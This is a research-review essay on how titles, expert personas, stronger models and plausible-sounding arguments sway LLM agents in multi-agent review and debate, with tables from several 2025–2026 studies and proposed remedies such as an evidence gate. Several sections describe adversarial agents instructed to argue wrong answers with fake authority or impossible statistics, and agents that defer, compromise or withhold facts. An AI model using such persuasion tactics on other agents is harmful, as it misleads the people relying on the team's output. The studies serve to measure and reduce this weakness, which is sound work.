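This is the smallest case of the DeGroot model, in which agents repeatedly average their own opinion with their neighbours'. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back towards each agent's first opinion. If the reviewer has stubbornness γ, its update becomes

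*y*′ = γ*y*₀ + (1 − γ)(*y* + *v*(*x* − *y*)),

where *y*₀ is the reviewer's first opinion. Now suppose the reviewer has any stubbornness at all and the author has none. The author keeps moving until it agrees with the reviewer, and once they agree the reviewer's equation reduces to *y* = γ*y*₀ + (1 − γ)*y*, which is true only if *y* = *y*₀. The reviewer gets its way completely. With a small γ this takes longer than most reviews would last, though. With γ = 0.1 and *w* = *v* = 0.3, the author is still at 0.45 after five rounds, compared with 0.50 if the reviewer isn't stubborn.

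Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to debates in which five agents answered multiple-choice questions over five rounds, and every agent read all the others. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The fit was close, with a mean squared error of 0.002, so the predicted probability of an answer was typically off by four or five percentage points. The fitted parameters varied a lot from question to question, which gave the model plenty of freedom to match the data.

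Bause and colleagues found that the most stubborn agents became the most influential. This follows partly from their formula, which multiplies by an agent's stubbornness (γ) to calculate its influence, so an agent with γ = 0 has none. Their other results are more informative. Agents that began with more confidence in one answer stuck to it more, and confidence relative to the other agents was among the best predictors of which agent would dominate. In some runs, they also gave each agent a role in its own system prompt, such as doctor, mathematician or careless student, and this changed how much influence the agent had. They did not separate the role's effect on the agent from its effect on the others, who may have noticed a different tone.

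*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proves that no opinion in the DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen model can leave the range of the agents' first opinions. If the author starts at 0.9 and the reviewer at 0.1, neither can reach 0.99. But an author that runs its function with n = 3 and sees the right total should reach it, and so should a reviewer that reads the output. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a constant bias term that pushes all the agents the same way. The two-agent model is best read as describing social pressure alone, without new evidence.

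### Officers, enlisted men and movie reviews

Barkett's thesis has the best evidence on what a senior title does to the agent that holds it. It builds on expectation states theory, which sociologists developed to explain why groups of supposed equals quickly become unequal. According to the theory, members form expectations about how much each person will contribute to the task, often from characteristics such as occupation or gender that may be irrelevant to it. Members who are expected to contribute more get more chances to speak, speak more assertively and have more influence, which appears to confirm the expectation. These expectations are relative, so raising one partner's rank lowers the other's. The theory predicts that the higher-ranked person will hold out more and the other will give way more.

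In 1972 Joseph Berger and colleagues tested whether rank affects how readily people change their judgments, using pairs of enlisted men in the US Air Force. They told each man that one of the pair was an officer and the other was enlisted. The two sat apart and judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, a task designed so that they could only guess. Each man made a first choice, saw his partner's, and made a final choice. The researchers counted how often a man kept his first choice when his partner disagreed. Their theory predicted that men who believed their partner outranked them would keep it less often, although rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

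Barkett replaced the airmen with pairs of language models and the rectangles with movie reviews, which the models rated from 0 to 1. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. Unlike Berger, Barkett made the titles relevant to the task. Like Berger's instructions, the prompt for the final rating encouraged revision. It described taking the partner's view into account as "both legitimate and valuable". Each condition had about 498 trials.

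| Pair and titles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano: senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano: equal status | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano senior, GPT-3.5-turbo junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano junior, GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, equal status | 75.7% | 77.9% |
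| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, no titles | 75.8% | 75.4% |

When two copies of the same model were given different titles, the "senior expert and team leader" deferred 18 points less often than under equal status, and the "junior trainee" deferred 15 points more often. More than half of the gap between them therefore came from the senior copy deferring less.

When the two models differed, the titles affected only the senior model. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 77.6% of trials as the junior and 77.9% as an equal. GPT-4.1-nano deferred in 75.7% of trials as an equal but only 37.1% as the senior. If we assume that a model covers the same fraction of the gap whenever it moves, we can use these rates as *w* and *v* in the two-agent formula. GPT-4.1-nano's weight would then rise from 0.51 to 0.68, although its partner deferred to it no more often than before. This is only a rough illustration because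 it extrapolates from a single round of ratings to a whole conversation.

The senior title may not be the only reason GPT-4.1-nano held out. The model was also told that its partner was a junior trainee, and it may have given a trainee's view less weight. The prompts also told the models whose judgment should prevail, so a senior copy that ignored its partner was partly following instructions. A reviewer that is told only its own title, as in Qiu and Gill's scripted experiment, might hold out less. The effect may also be limited to some models, since the senior title lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's deference by only 3.8 points.

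### Did the stronger model lead?

Barkett concludes that differences in capability dominate differences in status. The main evidence is that GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 77.9% of equal-status trials with a stronger model, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred in only 44.1% when paired with a copy of itself. Both the deferring model and its partner differ between these conditions, so the comparison can't show that GPT-3.5-turbo deferred because its partner was stronger.

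The rest of the table counts against the conclusion. GPT-4.1-nano deferred much more to GPT-3.5-turbo than to a copy of itself (75.7% against 42.5%), when it should have deferred less if models defer to more capable partners. Without titles, the two models deferred almost equally often (75.8% and 75.4%), so the stronger one had no advantage. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability, but without titles the model was told only that it had a partner, and then saw only a number from that partner.

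There is probably a duller explanation. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same rating, and a model can't move towards a partner that already agrees with it, but Barkett's deference rate still counts those trials in the total. Two different models presumably give identical ratings much less often, so both have more chances to defer, which would raise both rates by about the same amount. Both rates did rise by about 33 points. If this explanation is right, the thesis shows an effect of titles but provides no evidence about capability.

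### Expert prompts and accuracy

Giving the reviewer more influence helps if the reviewer is usually right. Bause and colleagues derive a version of this condition for debates, where giving more weight to confident agents improves on a plain average of opinions only when confidence is a good enough sign of competence. If a title makes a reviewer hold its position without making it more accurate, the author's correct loop is more likely to be overturned.

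In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave models difficult academic questions with personas such as "a world-class physics expert". Expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and an expert in the wrong field sometimes lowered it. Layperson and toddler personas often lowered it too. Many people expect a title to improve accuracy, and *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Knowledge at Wharton's article on the study, points out that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign roles. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said that people assumed personas would help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

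Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, in which a language model marks open-ended answers out of ten, expert personas raised the marks for extracting information (+0.65) and for science and engineering (+0.60), but lowered them for coding (−0.65) and slightly for mathematics (−0.10).

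One of their examples asks for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. Mistral-7B got this right without a persona, but with a mathematician persona it counted nine such outcomes.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona helps with what a model learned in its later training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but interferes with the facts and reasoning it learned earlier. In models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, any persona improved coding and reasoning scores, whether or not it matched the subject. That looks like an effect of a longer prompt. Most of their models were small and are now old, so the size of the losses may not carry over to current ones. But in these tests personas damaged the knowledge and strict reasoning that a code reviewer depends on,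 while improving the format and tone that make a review sound authoritative.

### Expert prompts and reviews

*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) tested several prompting techniques for writing reviews, first one at a time and then in combination. The best reviews came from combining instructions with a role. The final prompt told ChatGPT-4o that it was "a senior software engineer and expert" in the programming language, and it listed criteria, such as that comments should be easy to understand and act on. One participant called a review made with it "very impressive and interesting". The role worked well there as an addition to instructions, but participants praised the reviews for being clear and concise, which doesn't show that the reviews found more real bugs.

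*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compares human and machine reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. An open model, Gemma 3 27B, reviewed 600 of the papers twice, first with ordinary instructions and then with an "expert" prompt. Besides giving the model a title, the expert prompt drew attention to the importance of the problem, whether the evidence supports the claims, and alternative explanations. A language model then sorted every criticism and question into categories.

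| Measure | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Share of criticisms about concepts, significance or limitations | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Share of questions that guide revision | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The first row measures how fully a review argues for each criticism. A bare claim scores 1, a claim with evidence scores 2, and a claim with evidence and a reason linking the two scores 3. Criticisms that also add backing or address counterarguments score higher. The expert prompt raised this score far above the human level. It moved the model only part of the way towards the human reviewers in what it criticised, and further away from them in giving guidance on revision.

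Yang and colleagues warn that expert-style language can make a review look more authoritative without improving the judgment behind it. They did not check whether the criticisms were correct, so an argument they count as deeper might support a false objection. Gemma's labels for whether a criticism contained a developed argument matched a human's for 65% of a sample of 150, though a second model used as a check agreed with the human 89% of the time.

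In the off-by-one example, such a prompt might lead the reviewer to expand "off-by-one error" into a paragraph on how `range` treats its upper end, with the same wrong conclusion. If the author is more easily persuaded by a reasoned objection, as the older models in Tang and Lin's tests were, the prompt would give the reviewer a third source of influence, alongside trust and insistence.

### Senior agents and their duties

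A senior title also implies duties, such as weighing what others say instead of counting votes. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents perform them. Its benchmark, RI-Bench (for "role integrity"), gives an agent a senior role and documents that supposedly come from its subordinates. The evaluation covers eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 family.

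The main test copies ICLR's decision process, in which reviewers assess a paper, an area chair recommends acceptance or rejection, and a program chair decides. Xie and colleagues took 118 real submissions with known outcomes and had Claude Sonnet 5 write four new reviews of each. In the adversarial version, three vague, generic reviews argue against the real decision and one detailed review argues for it. In the control version, three detailed reviews argue for the real decision and one generic review argues against it. An area-chair agent and then a program-chair agent read the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply.

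Program chairs given only a title and a task ("You are the Program Chair at a top ML venue") followed the generic majority in 48% of decisions. That fell to 28% when the prompt also listed duties for the area chair and the program chair. The area chair's duties were to judge arguments "by evidential quality, not by counting votes" and to engage with substantive minority concerns. The program chair's duties were to decide independently, look into dissenting reviews in disputed cases, cite a specific concern, and override an area chair who had merely tallied votes.

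| Model | Followed generic majority, title only | Followed generic majority, with duties | Followed detailed majority, title only | Followed detailed majority, with duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% | 97% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
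| All eight models | 48% | 28% | 99% | 91% |

The last two columns show the price. Chairs with a list of duties also rejected more of the well-argued majorities. Taking the real decision as the standard, the duties gained 20 points when the majority was generic and wrong and lost 8 when it was detailed and right. They therefore pay off only if majorities of the wrong kind make up more than 8 / (20 + 8), or about 29%, of cases. For GLM-5.3 and Qwen the duties cost nothing, and for Claude Opus 5 they gained almost nothing and cost 6 points. (The real decision is only a reference point, since conferences make mistakes too.)

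Only part of the 48% reflects pressure from the majority. The agents disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time when they saw the paper alone, so the reviews account for about 17 points. Removing the scores from the reviews changed the rate by only 3 points. The number of reviewers seems to have mattered more. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs with only a title followed the generic majority in 28% of decisions when the split was two against one, 53% at three against one and 62% at four against one.

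The effect of stating the duties also varied in two other settings. Xie and colleagues planted a false procedural fact in one side's argument in a US Supreme Court case, then had agents in the role of a judge read the arguments. The correct record was available, and only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error. Stating the duties raised the share of rulings that openly corrected it from 9% to 25%. In the other setting, agents in the role of a UK parliamentary committee chair reported what witnesses said. Witnesses had attached two limitations to each claim, such as a small sample. Agents given only the title dropped both limitations in 47% of the claims they cited, compared with 33% for agents also given the duties. Three human annotators judged these omissions very differently, so the comparison between prompts is more reliable than the percentages.

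RI-Bench suggests that a title alone is a weak way to get an agent to do what the title describes, though it does not measure the effect of a title, because every agent had one. Xie and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on teams of agents that built games, in which adding a "CEO hierarchy" to the prompts "did not make much difference".

The program chairs, the most senior agents in the chain, added very little and almost never overruled the area chairs. When the prompt gave only titles, the final decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 adversarial cases. When the prompt listed the duty to override, it matched in 891 of 939. The same model played both chairs and read the same documents, so the two would have agreed most of the time anyway.

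This seems at odds with Barkett's senior raters, who held out against their partners, possibly because Barkett's models had already given a rating when they saw their partner's, while the program chair had made no decision before it read the recommendation. A title may help an agent keep a position it has already taken without prompting it to form one. No experiment here tests that directly. If it is true, a "senior" reviewer that reads the code and reports an error before it hears from the author will be hard to persuade otherwise, while one that reads the author's explanation first may agree with it.

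## Whether the title or the argument counts for more

An author can be right to defer to a senior reviewer, because titles often correlate with skill. We need a standard for how much an objection and the reviewer's title should influence the author before we can call deference excessive.

### How much an objection should count

Suppose an author gets 90 of 100 tasks right. Its reviewer objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. That makes 6 objections to wrong answers and 18 to right ones. Given only that the reviewer objected, an answer is 25% likely to be wrong (6 out of 24), so the author should keep it.

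Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds:

odds that the answer is wrong = prior odds × strength of the objection × what the title adds

The prior odds that the answer is wrong are 10 to 90, or 1/9. The objection is 3 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, so its strength is 3. An untitled reviewer adds a factor of 1, so the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 1 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

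Now suppose the team also has reviewers called "Senior Reviewer", who object to 60% of wrong answers but only 5% of right ones. Their objections are twelve times as likely on wrong answers, so the title multiplies the odds by a further 4. The odds that the answer is wrong become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%, and on a yes/no question the author should change its answer. An author that knows these rates is right to change its answer for "Senior Reviewer" but not for "Agent 2", even though this is a label effect.

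The author should switch only when the combined factor exceeds 9. This is the same break-even ratio as before, because an author that always obeys changes its answer every time the reviewer objects.

The title should matter less once the author can check the objection. Say the author runs its loop with n = 3 and gets the correct total of 6. If right code passes this test 99% of the time and wrong code passes 5% of the time, passing divides the odds that the loop is wrong by about 20. The author should then put the chance that its loop is wrong at only 6%, even after the senior reviewer's objection.

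### When the reviewer is the same model

In many teams the author and the reviewer are calls to the same model. Suppose the reviewer answers the same yes/no question on its own and is right as often as the author. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and because they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements. Mistakes they share make disagreements rarer but don't change this split. Calling one copy "Senior Reviewer" doesn't change it either, so the title is no reason to favor that copy's answer.

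A title can carry information if the copies differ in some other way. The reviewer may have tools, as Anthropic's evaluator does when it opens the live web page, or it may have read documents that the author hasn't, like the Corroborator in Waites's system. Different instructions are harder to judge, because a prompt to look for faults will probably turn up more real faults and more imaginary ones, much as the duties in RI-Bench both helped and hurt. In all these cases it would be more useful to describe the difference itself. The author can reason better from knowing that the reviewer ran the tests than from the title "senior", which mostly reflects the builder's choice of words.

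A second agent's approval also adds less than it seems to when the agents are copies. Batra and colleagues had three copies of a small open model answer the same questions, and measured how strongly their successes and failures coincide. If this correlation is ρ, the three copies are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. Copies that reconsidered alone for three rounds were worth 1.27 to 1.62 voters, depending on the model. Copies that debated for three rounds were worth 1.07. Some of the overlap only reflects that certain questions are easy or hard for everyone. But a heading like the one in Qiu and Gill's prompts, which tells the author that a reviewer and a critic agree, should count for little more than one opinion if the two are copies that have talked to each other.

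### Stronger opponents without titles

Hovland and Weiss kept the article the same and changed the source named for it. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) did roughly the reverse, keeping the names neutral and changing which model wrote the messages.

A deciding agent received a question and the opinions of five peers. Each opinion had a heading such as "Response from agent 3", followed by an answer and a one-sentence reason. Some peers had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, and the rest answered honestly. The questions covered social bias (BBQ), difficult academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), whether a request needs a software tool (tool awareness), and which of ten tools fits a request (tool selection).

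The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy when it ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Its opponents ran either on the same model or on the larger Qwen2.5 14B.

| Task | One opponent, 7B | One opponent, 14B | Three opponents, 7B | Three opponents, 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social bias | 88.9% | 87.2% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Academic questions | 38.8% | 37.6% | 29.9% | 22.6% |
| Tool awareness | 57.8% | 56.4% | 46.4% | 28.0% |
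| Tool selection | 73.8% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 61.4% |

Stronger opponents caused larger losses on every task, although the headings didn't mark them as stronger. With three opponents, the extra loss was 5 to 18 points. With one, which is closer to an ordinary review, it was 1 to 2 points on three tasks and 6 on tool selection. When Qwen2.5 14B was the deciding agent, replacing its three 14B opponents with 7B ones raised its accuracy on academic questions from 31.3% to 37.4%.

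An opponent's ability doesn't fully explain how persuasive it is. The 7B agent scored 25.2% on the academic questions against three GPT-4o opponents, higher than its 22.6% against Qwen2.5 14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily persuaded by text from its own family. GPT-4o may also have argued less forcefully for answers it was told to defend.

Even without titles, the opponents could claim authority, because their instructions allowed them to rely on "fake authority" in their reasons. A stronger model might invent better credentials. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues told three opponents to present themselves as highly credible experts and to stress their experience. This did no further harm to the 7B agent, but it did harm the 14B agent on the academic questions. It also lowered the 14B agent's score by up to 7 points on some social-bias questions where the text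 left the answer open. Where the text settled the answer, claims of expertise had no effect.

Length swayed these models, though it would not sway the same reader. A single opponent that wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence lowered the 14B agent's accuracy by about 10 points on social-bias questions whose text contained the answer. An "expert" prompt could therefore give a reviewer more influence by making it write longer justifications, even if the author never sees the title.

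The deciding agent here is partly like an author but closer to an editor with five referee reports. It had given no answer of its own before reading the other agents' answers, and it was prompted to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents".

### Teams that know who the expert is

If agents deferred to titles, a team that knew which member was the expert would do about as well as that expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

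Three of the study's tasks come from research on human groups. In two, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon or a yacht fire at sea. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. Only one agent had the expert information. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture.

Pappu and colleagues split the team's shortfall relative to its expert into two parts. The identification gap is how much better the team does when the prompt names the expert, which measures the performance lost by not knowing whom to trust. The leveraging gap is how far the team still falls short of the expert after the prompt names it, which measures the performance lost by not using what the expert knows.

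The prompt that named the expert was much stronger than a title. It described Agent X's individual ranking as the most accurate and instructed the other agents to adopt it as their baseline and avoid "compromising or averaging". The table gives ranking errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
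| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert had no effect on the moon task and very little on the sea task. On the student president task, it closed a little under half of the shortfall. Discussion itself was not what made the answers worse, since four agents with the expert information did about as well as one (last column).

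The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because they compromised with their expert instead of deferring. In one moon-ranking conversation, an agent wanted to move a heating unit up to seventh place, the expert explained why it should stay low, and a third agent proposed eighth as a compromise. A language model sorted the turns of such conversations into categories. On the moon and student-president tasks, teams whose non-experts offered more compromises finished further behind the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while those whose non-experts deferred more finished closer (−0.44 and −0.68). Teams also tended to do worse when their experts accommodated the group. None of these correlations was significant on the sea task, and a correlation can't show that compromising caused the errors.

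The other tests used benchmark questions and stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In these tests, the expert on each question was whichever agent did best on it. The last column below is the accuracy a team would reach if it adopted a correct answer whenever a member had one.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Some member right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
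| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The abstract says that teams lose up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but that figure is the relative gap between 28% and 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam for teams that were not told. When the prompt named the expert, the gap fell to 24% on that exam and to between 4% and 7% on the others. Teams that were told also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. So naming the expert helped, but the name here was a very good hint about which answer was right. The SimpleQA prompt even described the expert's answer as "known to be correct". Copying that answer would have scored 62.3%, and the team scored 60%.

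The results on Humanity's Last Exam are the best evidence that agents do not simply obey a designated expert. The prompt told them to treat the expert's answer as the default unless they could find a concrete flaw, yet they scored 11.5 points lower than they would have by copying it. Compliance was also hard to get on the moon task. An automatic search for better wording cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, but only with a prompt that said the safest strategy was to copy the expert exactly. The team still did worse than the expert alone, whose error in that comparison was 13.6.

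This seems to conflict with the results on medical questions, where a board-certified physician's bare opinion halved a model's score, but the situations differ in a way that probably matters. Mammen and colleagues' models had no answer of their own and heard only one opinion. An agent in one of these teams had already stated an opinion, and it heard from two other non-experts as well as the expert. Errors grew as teams went from two agents to eight, so an author with a single reviewer may well defer more readily than these teams did. Deferring was also correct for these teams, whereas Tang and Lin's models lost accuracy by deferring to a specialist who was usually wrong.

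### A CEO for a swarm

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the game-building experiment that Xie and colleagues cite. Swarms of up to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. One prompt only told the agents to form teams. Another listed the types of teams to form, such as core programming or play testing. The "CEO hierarchy" prompt made one agent the CEO and told the later ones to take assignments from it.

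The choice of prompt hardly mattered. All the games were bad, with inscrutable interfaces, and they did not run at human speed.

Anthropic's results don't show whether agents ignore titles, because Anthropic did not measure deference. A swarm could follow every order from its CEO and still build a bad game if the CEO agent had no better taste than the other agents. And when every game is bad, comparing their quality can't show whether the prompts had different effects. Anthropic also published the share of proposed code changes that the swarm merged and how much the agents worked on each other's files, but its charts average both measures over the three prompts, so they don't show differences between prompts either. Counting how often an agent dropped its own plan after the CEO assigned it something else would have tested deference. But that count would not separate the effect of the title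 from the effect of the instruction to take assignments, a problem Barkett's prompts also had.

Model choice made a large difference to coordination. Swarms of 80 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposed changes and swarms of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both closed few of them, while newer models closed most of theirs.

Another experiment in the same article gave agents no titles and tested whether good evidence was enough to sway a group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own that together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%. Some agents may have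 kept their facts to themselves, so the errors may not all come from agents ignoring each other. Still, with most models, an agent was in a weak position when it alone had the decisive argument.

### Arguments that only look good

A bad argument from a reviewer can also persuade an author. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace chat in which four sources, including an internal analyst and a senior authority, disagreed about a number such as a company's customer retention rate. They varied only the analyst's message, which either just stated a figure or also gave a plausible method, with statistics that were valid, missing or impossible.

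In one version the analyst put customer retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 customers, the interval should be about

±1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2400) = ±2.0 points,

which is more than sixty times wider. Shown such a claim alone and asked to review the statistics, the six models named this flaw at least 95% of the time.

In the chat, the models mostly accepted the analyst's impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate from 0 (the average of the other sources) to 1 (the analyst's figure). When the analyst disagreed with all the other sources, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and 0.48. A bare figure from the same analyst had almost no influence, and neither did jargon from the wrong field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but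 still estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far from the other sources' 82%.

An analyst's rigorous-sounding method outweighed several other sources, one of them senior, though the comparison was uneven because only the analyst's reasoning changed. The finding that the argument counts for more than the title is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models responded to whether a message read like proper analysis and did little to check its numbers. A reviewer that claims to have run `range(1, n + 1)` and got the wrong total might persuade them in the same way, whatever its title.

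### Comparing the sizes

The results above come in different units, and some of the experiments changed more than the thing they set out to measure.

| What changed | Result | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An expert label on an identical argument (Tang and Lin) | 4.4 to 5.6 points more reversals in older models, 2.0 in newer ones | nothing |
| "Tenured professor" instead of an ordinary person (Batra and colleagues) | odds × 1.01 to 2.2 | nothing |
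| An argument added to an expert's bare answer (Tang and Lin) | 12.7 to 35.6 points more reversals in older models, −3.2 to +4.0 in newer ones | the amount of filler |
| A stronger model arguing, with one opponent (Ko and colleagues) | 1 to 6 points less accuracy | style, length, perhaps invented credentials |
| Naming the real expert (Pappu and colleagues) | 0 to 12 points more accuracy | orders to follow it, and a hint at the answer |

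The filler confounds the comparisons of arguments but not the comparisons of labels. For older models, the argument effects are so much larger than the label effects that the filler is unlikely to account for all of the difference. For newer models, both effects are small, so the table doesn't support a ranking. Barkett's comparison of capability with status is too confounded to help.

Batra and colleagues come closest to measuring the effects of titles and arguments on the same scale. They removed parts of a peer's message and measured how far the rest moved the odds towards the peer's answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, the professor's title multiplied the odds by 1.08, the bare answer by 1.8, and the reasoning without the answer by 3.7. In Gemma-4-E4B, the title multiplied them by 2.2 and the reasoning by roughly 30 (calculated from the published shares). The reasoning came from real debates and the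 titles from constructed messages, so the comparison is only approximate.

In that study, labeling a message as the model's own earlier opinion had more effect than the label "professor". When the researchers swapped the headings on two messages, so that a peer's text appeared as the model's own earlier opinion, the odds of the model giving that text's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference. Ni found that a worked answer protected a model about equally well whoever had supposedly written it, so the size of the labeling effect may depend on the setup.

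An author agent's own explanation is a poor guide to whether the title or the argument changed its answer. Batra and colleagues stopped agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. Among answers that would change during debate, 49% to 65% had already changed at that point, before the agent had written any reasoning. When agents reconsidered alone, the figure was 13% to 35%. An author agent that writes "the reviewer is right about the loop bound" may be explaining a decision it had already made.

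Comparisons of the title and the argument also depend on how widely the experimenter varies each. A professor versus a member of the public is a wide gap in status. A two-sentence argument versus no argument is a modest gap in content, and a failing test case versus "looks wrong to me" would be a larger one. An experimenter can make either the title or the argument appear to matter more by varying the other only slightly.

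### Crossing the title with the argument

A direct test would assign good and bad objections to both titled and untitled reviewers, then check whether a bad objection from a titled reviewer beats a good one from an untitled reviewer. None of these studies publishes that comparison. Batra and colleagues crossed status and track record with strong and weak arguments but did not report results separately by argument strength. Pradhan and Goley varied the analyst's argument and the description of the senior authority, but the analyst and the authority were different speakers.

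Tang and Lin's published rates are enough to work out something close to it. In their test with identical arguments, the source argued for the right answer whenever the model had started with the wrong one. Combining their reversal rates with the label's effects on reversals and accuracy gives how often each model adopted the source's answer:

| Model and argument | Anonymous source | Expert source |
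| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, argument for a wrong answer | 22.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, argument for a right answer | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, argument for a wrong answer | 19.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, argument for a right answer | 46.2% | 57.7% |

An anonymous source with a right argument persuaded both models about twice as often as an expert with a wrong one, so the title did not outweigh the argument on these questions. The expert title raised the success rate of wrong arguments by about five percentage points in each model, but it did not help right arguments persuade GPT-4o-mini.

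The rows for right answers rest on only 21 and 26 questions. The model had got these questions wrong, so it may have been unsure of them and easy to persuade with any argument. In the bare-answer test, Claude Sonnet 4 was only 1.1 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one when the expert objected. With an argument to read, the ratio was 2.3. The questions and prompts differed between the two tests, but the model seems to have been responding to the arguments and not just to its own doubts.

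An objection's correctness is separate from the strength of its argument. In the running example, a reviewer could misquote the Python documentation at length in support of `range(1, n)`, or just say "check your bounds" to an author whose loop is broken. A full test would vary the title, the strength of the argument and whether the objection is correct, which makes eight versions of the message. With a fixed set of tasks and stored first answers, each task would need eight second passes, and the author should be able to run its code in at least some of them.

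## Ways to limit undue deference to a title

A builder can change what the author agent reads about its reviewer, what the author writes down before the review arrives, or the author model itself. None of these changes helps much if the software sends back every draft that scores too low, because the author then has to comply regardless of what it thinks of the reviewer.

All the remedies make the author change its answers less often, which is also what a stubborn author does. The break-even rule can tell the two apart. Suppose a remedy lowers the rate at which the author changes right answers by Δ*h* and the rate at which it changes wrong answers by Δ*b*. With *a* as the share of first answers that are right, accuracy rises only if

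*a*Δ*h* > (1 − *a*)Δ*b*.

Crude remedies look good on strong authors because an author that starts at 90% accuracy can give up almost nine points of useful correction for each point of harmful reversal it avoids and still improve overall. An author that starts at 50% can give up less than one.

### An evidence gate

An evidence gate is an instruction to revise only if the task evidence supports the change. Tang and Lin added one to their expert prompt, instructing the model to "revise only if the excerpt supports the change" and to trust the excerpt over the source's label if the disagreement came with no new evidence.

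They first tried it on an expert who gave only an answer. Their published reversal rates imply about 500 questions each for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 300 for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Right answers lost, no gate | Right answers lost, gate | Wrong answers fixed, no gate | Wrong answers fixed, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 41 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 19 | 14 | 17 |
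| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| All three | 171 | 76 | 39 | 45 |

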